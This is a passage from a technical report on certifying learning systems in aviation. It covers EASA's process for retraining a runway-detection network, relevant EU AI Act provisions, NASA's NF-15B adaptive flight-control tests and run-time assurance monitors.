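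The developer's engineers look at the images and find the cause. European rules require the company responsible for the design to collect and analyse such reports and to tell EASA about any potentially unsafe condition. EASA then decides whether the condition is unsafe and, if so, what operators must do and by when. It can make those actions mandatory by issuing an airworthiness directive. Here the system flagged its output as uncertain in good weather, so EASA might accept a notice asking pilots not to use the guidance at that airfield. A directive would be more likely if the detector had shown the runway in the wrong place with high confidence. The reports, analysis and decision go on file.

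### Training and testing the new version

If the developer decides to retrain, it first adds runway lighting to the operational design domain and collects images that show it. People mark the runway corners in each image, and others check the labels. In EASA's example, the developer checks labels using manual review, a standard statistical sampling method, and comparison with other data sources.

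Images from one airfield are not enough. The developer of the landing system avoids testing the network only on runways it trained on, since it could do well by memorizing them. If five more airfields install the same lights, the developer might use four of the six for training and validation and keep two for the test.

That choice largely determines how long the update takes. At 80 approaches a month each, the two test airfields provide 160 cases a month. As with the pedestrian detector, showing an error rate below one in 1,000 with 95% confidence takes 2,995 cases without an error, which here means almost 19 months. A limit of one in 100 takes 299 cases, which is less than two months. If 5% of the fleet's approaches are to lit runways, the looser limit allows at most

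$$0.05 \times 0.01 = 0.0005$$

errors per approach across the fleet. That average may look acceptable, but a pilot based at one of these airfields could still face an error rate of one in 100. The developer has to justify its choice in the safety assessment, and EASA has to accept it. The calculation is also optimistic, because several hundred approaches to the same two runways are not fully independent. Dedicated test flights to other runways would provide better evidence at a higher cost.

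The developer also runs the original test set to check whether the new version performs worse on runways without the lights. The developer then converts the model for the aircraft's processor and measures its performance there.

It is not entirely clear how much of the other approval work the developer has to repeat, because Issue 02 has no separate objectives for a model that keeps its task but gets new training data. The closest match is transfer learning, in which a developer further trains an already trained network for a new or related task. EASA applies almost all the learning assurance objectives again in that case, but allows more credit for earlier work in other kinds of reuse.

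| What changes | EASA's example | Data objectives | Training objectives | Implementation objectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installation | Another airport | Repeat | Repeat most | Repeat most |
| Application | Detecting drones as well as aircraft | Repeat | Repeat | Repeat |
| Development environment | A newer version of the training software | Mostly take credit | Repeat | Repeat |
| Processor | A new platform for the finished model | Mostly take credit | Mostly take credit | Repeat |

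New lights don't quite fit any row of EASA's table. They resemble a change of installation, but EASA expects that change to bring no new operating parameters, and lighting is an operating parameter. EASA also notes that modifications to previously developed models are "not warranted", but doesn't explain whether it advises against them or only means that the table assumes none. Until EASA clarifies this, a developer would do well to plan on repeating nearly everything.

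### Classifying and releasing the change

European rules divide changes to an approved design into minor and major ones. A company with the right design approval can classify the switch to the new detector and approve it itself if it is minor. A major change normally goes to EASA for approval.

There are no settled criteria for classifying a change to a learned model as major or minor. In Issue 02, EASA writes that new criteria may be required, and it lists the rule on classifying changes, point 21.A.91, among those that might need additional guidance. EASA's guidance for conventional software generally treats a change to level A or B code as major, unless it only varies a parameter within a range the developer has already verified. At level C, the highest level EASA currently accepts for a learned model, a change to the code is major if it is deep. Retraining can alter millions of weights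 without changing any code, so a developer could argue for either classification. The number of images on which the old and new versions disagree would be a better guide than the number of lines or weights changed.

After approval, the new version gets its own part number, mechanics load it, and pilots receive a notice that they may use the guidance at the lit runways again. The fleet flies with two versions for a few weeks, and the maintenance records show which version each aircraft has. Under CM-01, the developer controls the training, validation and test data sets, and the tools that processed them, in the same way as the model.

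### When the loop gets shorter

A developer could automate most of this. The instrument landing system could supply the labels, a server could retrain the model every night, and a program could run the tests and write the report. As with the carmaker's nightly updates, this process would be online learning only if new versions were released without a person approving them first.

The difference is thus that each update has an identified version and a person decides whether to release it. A server can number and archive a new model every night without help, but the human decision is harder to preserve. An engineer who receives 250 new versions a year, each with the same one-page report of passed tests, has little reason to refuse any and little time to look at the data. Her approval adds something only if she can reject a version for reasons the automatic tests don't cover. An assessor could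 ask how often she has done so, and why.

Monitoring also sets a practical limit on how often a model can be updated. The threshold for the runway lights needed a month of approaches at one airfield. A version that lasts one night makes two or three approaches there, too few to show whether it is performing as expected. A developer that wanted to release versions faster than its SA-03 evaluation period would need much more traffic or would have to rely almost entirely on tests before release.

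The engineer could also approve the update procedure once instead of each result. She would fix the data sources, training method, tests and largest permitted change in advance, and the server would then update the model without further approval. This would be online learning, but the authority would at least have examined the limits on the changes. The closest provision in existing aviation guidance is the exception for parameters that vary within a verified range, which suits a camera's calibration angle better than a neural network's millions of weights.

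### The EU Artificial Intelligence Act

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act explicitly allows changes fixed in advance. Under Article 43(4), a high-risk AI system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. For a system that continues to learn in use, a change to the system or its performance is not a substantial modification if the provider determined it at the time of the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. The documentation must also explain how the provider will keep the system in compliance, so a general statement that the model will improve with use would hardly be enough.

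For systems that continue to learn, Article 15(4) also requires the provider to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and to take measures against any such feedback loop that remains. A runway detector that kept learning could easily produce one. If it showed the centreline slightly too far to the left, pilots would follow it to the left, and if it then treated their flight paths as correct, each approach would reinforce the error. Offline retraining on the same flights could produce the same loop, but engineers would have a chance to notice it before release.

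Neither article applies directly to aircraft or cars. As adopted in 2024, the Act applies its requirements directly to AI in products such as lifts and toys, but for aviation, road vehicles, railways and several other sectors, Article 2(2) applies little more than Articles 102 to 109, which amend those sectors' laws. Article 108 amends the basic aviation regulation, and Articles 107 and 109 amend two regulations on motor vehicles. These amendments require the EU's rule-makers to take the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act into account when they adopt further rules on AI safety components, but place no new duty directly on manufacturers.

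The sector rules carry over Section 2 of the EU AI Act's chapter on high-risk systems, which includes Article 15's condition on feedback loops. They do not carry over Section 5, which contains the exemption in Article 43(4) for changes fixed in advance. EASA therefore wrote NPA 2025-07 in response to Section 2, and these provisions do not require it to create an equivalent exemption.

In November 2025, the Commission proposed amending both the Act and the basic aviation regulation, mainly to simplify and postpone the requirements for high-risk systems. Anyone relying on these articles should check the current consolidated texts.

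EASA's position is much stricter than the Act's, but the two are compatible. Article 15(4) sets a condition for systems that continue to learn but gives nobody a right to sell one, so the condition would not apply where a sector rule required frozen models. The Act also does not prevent EASA from choosing to adopt the idea behind Article 43(4) when it writes criteria for classifying changes to learned models. EASA could let a developer agree a retraining procedure and its limits in advance, and treat each new version within those limits as a minor change. A person at the developer would still approve every version, but the runway detector could be ready for new lights or snow considerably sooner.

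## Adaptive flight controllers and what approving one would take

Engineers have already flown aircraft whose controllers keep learning. NASA built its Intelligent Flight Control System to help pilots keep control of a damaged aircraft. In early 2006, it began flying a modified F-15 fighter to test a version whose neural networks learned in flight. The networks could change their weights 80 times a second without anyone approving each change, so this was online learning. But the network for pitch had only seven weights, whereas one that finds runways in camera images may have millions.

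### A fighter that learned in flight

A reference model first calculates how the aircraft should respond to the pilot's stick movements. A conventional controller then uses a simplified model of the F-15 to work out how to move the control surfaces, and corrects the remaining errors through feedback. The neural networks add a further correction. If a tail surface jams, the aircraft stops following the reference model, and the networks learn from the difference without first identifying the fault.

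Burken, Hanson and colleagues, in *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, give the learning rule. In slightly simplified notation, it is

$$u = W^{T}B, \qquad \dot W = -G\,\big(ZB + L\,|Z|\,W\big)$$

Here $B$ contains the network's inputs, such as the commanded acceleration, $W$ contains its weights, and $u$ is the correction. The learning signal $Z$ comes from the tracking error, which is the difference between the reference model's motion and the aircraft's actual motion. $G$ sets the speed of learning, and $L$ limits how large the weights grow.

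Suppose a network has a single weight that starts at zero, with $B = 1$, $Z = 0.5$, $G = 0.4$ and $L = 0.1$. The weight initially changes by −0.2 per second, or −0.0025 per update. If the error never shrank, the weight would approach −10, where the two terms in the brackets cancel. Normally the correction reduces the error long before that, which slows learning.

NASA made the networks ignore errors inside a "dead zone" and put fixed limits on their weights. Engineers set the dead zone at 120% of the errors they saw when flying an undamaged aircraft in a simulator. The learning software ran on a single research computer, while separate, redundant flight computers contained further limits and safety monitors.

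In one set of tests, software simulated damage by moving two small surfaces ahead of the wing, which made the aircraft less stable in pitch. Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* reports how close the pitch control loop came to instability. At the most severe setting flown both with and without learning, the loop without learning could lose about 18% of its gain (the strength of its response) before becoming unstable, and the loop with learning could lose about 44%. Learning also raised the phase margin, the extra lag the loop could tolerate, from 17 to 46 degrees.

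However, the weights did not settle when the pilot repeated a test that involved moving the stick back and forth at increasing speed, and one reached its limit. The aircraft followed the reference model more closely, but the gain kept rising, which reduced the stability margin at high frequencies. Bosworth warned that the rising gain could eventually interact harmfully with the airframe's own vibrations. The networks learned from tracking error and had no measurement of stability, so they could keep reducing the error while also reducing the stability margin.

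In another set of tests, software simulated a failure by holding the left stabilator still. The stabilators are tail surfaces that control both pitch and roll, so moving the stick forward or back produced only half the expected pitching force and also rolled the aircraft. Two pilots flew in close formation with another aircraft and rated the handling from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). Without the simulated failure, they rated it 2 or 3.

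*Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, by Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, reports that learning generally improved the pitch response and in one case reduced the unwanted roll by about 30%. But one pilot rated roll control at 7 for two of the three stabilator positions, because the aircraft rocked from side to side when he tried to hold formation. This is a pilot-induced oscillation, in which the pilot's corrections are out of step with the aircraft's motion and make it worse.

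One pilot gave ratings of 6 and 5 the first time he flew with the jammed stabilator and no network, but 3 and 3 on a later flight. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes concluded that the pilots themselves had learned to handle the failure, partly by unconsciously moving the stick diagonally, and that this could have affected the networks' learning. Because there were only two pilots and both were adapting, the ratings are weak evidence about how much the networks helped.

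### What the stability proof did not cover

The controller oscillated even though its design came with a mathematical proof of stability. A Lyapunov proof uses a quantity that behaves somewhat like energy. For a controller with one weight it could be

$$V = e^2 + \frac{(W-W^*)^2}{G}$$

where $e$ is the tracking error and $W^*$ is the ideal weight, which nobody knows. If $V$ always falls when it is above a certain level, neither the error nor the weight can grow without limit.

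The F-15 proof guaranteed only that the error would stay bounded, not that it would be small or that the weights would reach their ideal values. For example, an aircraft that rocks 10 degrees to each side forever still has a bounded error.

Such proofs also depend on assumptions. One example in *Verification of Adaptive Systems* (Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues, 2016) is the assumption that the controller works in continuous time, when a digital computer works in steps. On the F-15, signals between the networks and the flight computer were four or five steps late, a delay of 50 to 63 milliseconds.

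Burken and colleagues explain how this delay contributed to the oscillation. The network took the output of the conventional feedback controller as an input. That output and the learning signal came from the same error and usually had the same sign, so the weight on that input tended to grow in one direction. When the pilot moved the stick, the delay produced an error, the error increased the weight, and the larger weight eventually made the aircraft oscillate. The oscillation produced more error, which made the weight grow faster.

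The dead zone, meant to keep the network from learning from trivial errors, was also a problem. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes found that a larger value for one of the roll weights would have restored a normal roll response. That weight did not adjust because every roll error during the formation task, including those in the oscillation, fell inside its dead zone.

Engineers needed flight tests to discover the fault in the first design. Burken and colleagues then removed the troublesome input, simplified the dead zones, slowed learning during aggressive manoeuvres and made old weights decay. With the stabilator jammed, the largest roll-rate error in a banking manoeuvre was about 14 degrees per second without learning, about the same or worse with the first design, and 7 with the new one. Average pilot ratings for precise formation flying, where lower is better, were 4 without learning, 5 with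 the first design and 3 with the new one.

Other adaptive controllers have flown, mostly on military and research aircraft. Wilkinson and colleagues list several, including one on a small unmanned model of a commercial aircraft and one in production for a guided bomb, but give no flight results. According to Burken and colleagues, research on adaptive control began in the early 1950s and declined after an X-15, a rocket-powered research aircraft, crashed. *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software* (Jacklin, 2008) attributes the absence of learning controllers from commercial aircraft to the certification process. In 2016, Wilkinson and colleagues still knew of none in commercial use.

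### What the certification studies concluded

*Certification Considerations for Adaptive Systems* (Bhattacharyya, Cofer and colleagues, 2015), a study for NASA by Rockwell Collins and the research company SIFT, describes the basic conflict between adaptive systems and civil certification. Certification assumes that developers can completely specify and verify a system's correct behaviour before it operates. The study sorts adaptive and intelligent algorithms by approach and identifies the certification gaps for each.

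Wilkinson and colleagues examined the problem in more detail for the FAA, although their report is not FAA policy. They went through DO-178C, the airborne software standard, using an example controller that learns continuously but applies what it has learned only after a trigger, such as a pilot command or a detected failure. They claim that many of the standard's objectives are harder to meet with this controller, but not that it fails particular ones outright.

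| DO-178C activity | Why learning makes it harder | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Writing requirements | The learned values depend on the aircraft's history, so the requirements may not cover all its behaviour | Use mathematical models of the whole system as software requirements |
| Reviewing requirements and code | Reviewers cannot easily confirm by reading that the stability properties survive in the code | Formal methods, which use mathematical proof to check software |
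| Checking time and memory use | The worst case may depend on the learned values | Set limits for the system and monitor them in flight |
| Testing | Tests cannot cover every learned value, and the right result is hard to predict | Rely more on proof and simulation, and use models to predict results |
| Measuring test coverage | Running every line of code does not exercise every learned value | A new measure, which nobody has developed |

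Learning doesn't complicate some objectives, such as building the program for the aircraft's computer, and may not complicate others, such as following coding standards or keeping one program from interfering with another. Wilkinson and colleagues ran out of resources before finishing the analysis, so the list of difficult objectives may be incomplete.

The main difficulty is that even one adjustable parameter can take infinitely many values within its permitted range. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest dividing the values into classes within which the controller behaves alike, so that one test could represent each class, but they did not know how to do this reliably. Even if it were possible, ten ranges for each of the F-15's seven pitch weights would give ten million combinations. Testing that many might be feasible in simulation, but testing a much larger network this way would not be.

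More broadly, they recommend that the developer restrict learning at the level of the whole aircraft system before writing the software. The developer would keep each parameter within a range proven stable, specify when learning may affect the controls, and provide a fallback in case the system leaves its limits. The controller would learn only when the aircraft's motion provided useful information, so that it did not adapt to sensor noise. The developer would then assemble the evidence in a structured safety case.

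Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that these methods fit the existing regulatory framework without major change. In its 2023 roadmap, EASA expects large changes. The two views are compatible because EASA was writing about machine learning in general, while Wilkinson and colleagues considered a controller with a limited set of parameters and a known mathematical structure. Even for this simpler case, some of the necessary tools did not exist in 2016, and the team recommended trying the method on a real adaptive system, including flight tests.

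### Run-time assurance

Another approach is to protect the aircraft from the learning component instead of proving that the component is safe. In run-time assurance, a simple monitor checks that the aircraft stays within safe limits on quantities such as height and speed. If the aircraft gets too close to a limit, the monitor hands control to a fallback that the developer has verified by conventional methods. *Run Time Assurance as an Alternate Concept to Contemporary Development Assurance Processes* (Peterson, DeVore and colleagues, 2020) presents this approach as an alternative to development assurance.

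ASTM International's standard F3269, first published in 2017 for unmanned aircraft, covers the method. According to the Collins Aerospace slides *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020), the goal of that work is that the FAA would accept the monitor and its surrounding design as sufficient, so a manufacturer could keep developing a complex function without recertifying the aircraft. This concerns changes made by engineers, but the reasoning also applies to changes a system makes to itself, provided it cannot alter the monitor or the fallback.

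Suppose an unmanned aircraft must stay at least 30 metres above flat ground, and a learning controller flies it. If the aircraft descends too fast, switching to the fallback takes a time $\tau$. During that time, the developer has to assume that the learning controller does the worst thing possible and accelerates the aircraft downwards at $b$, the most it can achieve. The fallback then pulls up with acceleration $a$. Starting from a descent speed $v$, the aircraft loses a height of

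$$d = v\tau + \tfrac{1}{2}b\tau^2 + \frac{(v+b\tau)^2}{2a}$$

If $v$ is 10 metres per second, $\tau$ is half a second, and $a$ and $b$ are both 4 metres per second squared, the aircraft loses 5 + 0.5 + 18 = 23.5 metres. At that descent speed, the monitor must switch at 53.5 metres or higher.

This calculation does not use the learning controller's weights, so the developer can verify the monitor and the fallback once, and the result holds however much the controller learns afterwards. If the controller gets worse, the fallback will take over more often, and the aircraft may become useless for its job but will stay above 30 metres.

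The calculation depends on the aircraft being able to pull up as expected, but damage can reduce that ability, and damage was the reason for putting learning networks in the F-15. If damage halves $a$ to 2 metres per second squared, the aircraft loses 41.5 metres and sinks to 12 metres. If $a$ falls to 1 metre per second squared, the aircraft hits the ground.

In *Certification for Adaptive Controls*, Rushby describes a certified controller guarding an untrusted adaptive one, and he considers it more or less known how to certify that arrangement. But the certified controller can no longer serve as the guard after damage, because it was designed for an intact aircraft. The aircraft then needs some way to determine when to switch to the adaptive controller. Rushby thinks an automatic switch would be impossible to certify and that pilots would never use a manual one.

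Run-time assurance has also worked in flight with a neural network. Cofer's *Machine Learning and the Unknown Unknowns* reports a demonstration that used it to guarantee that a collision avoidance system would not behave in unintended ways. The method suits collision avoidance if the aircraft has reliable position data for the other aircraft, because engineers can express a safe distance in metres.

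A runway detector is much harder to protect in this way. A landing aircraft has to approach the ground, so a minimum height can't serve as the envelope. To recognise a wrong answer, the monitor would need an independent source for the runway's position, such as an instrument landing system. The pilot can use that source directly where it is available and accurate, and elsewhere the monitor has nothing to compare the detector with. A pedestrian detector has the same problem, because braking is a good fallback only if something else in the car detects the person.

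The Collins slides also propose monitoring the learned component by checking for inputs on which it is known to perform badly and for specific patterns of activity inside the network. This could help a frozen detector, but if the network keeps learning, the same internal pattern may change meaning, and inputs it once handled well may become difficult. The monitor would then need new evidence after each update, which run-time assurance was supposed to avoid.

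### Which obstacles these methods remove

Run-time assurance answers the FAA's objection that nobody can qualify every version of a learning system, but only where staying within a fixed envelope is enough to keep the aircraft safe. In those cases, the evidence covers the monitor and the fallback, which do not change. If a controller has few parameters, proven limits on them also partly answer ISO and IEC's concern that behaviour drifts from what the developer tested.

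The methods are weaker against a system that learns something wrong without leaving the envelope. The roll errors in the F-15's oscillation were dangerous a few metres from another aircraft, but they were too small to fall outside the network's own dead zone, so a monitor for large deviations would probably have missed them too. A developer could add a monitor for oscillation, but only after anticipating that failure.

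Crews would still have difficulty predicting how the system would behave, and the aircraft's handling changes again when the fallback takes over. This happens when the aircraft is already close to a limit and the pilot has the least time to adjust.

Accident investigation looks more promising, judging by the F-15 programme. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes recorded the weights in flight, put them into a mathematical model of the aircraft and changed individual weights until they found the main cause of the strange roll response. Investigators could do the same after an accident if the controller were equally small and the recorder survived. Changing weights one at a time would be unlikely to reveal anything useful in a controller with millions of them.
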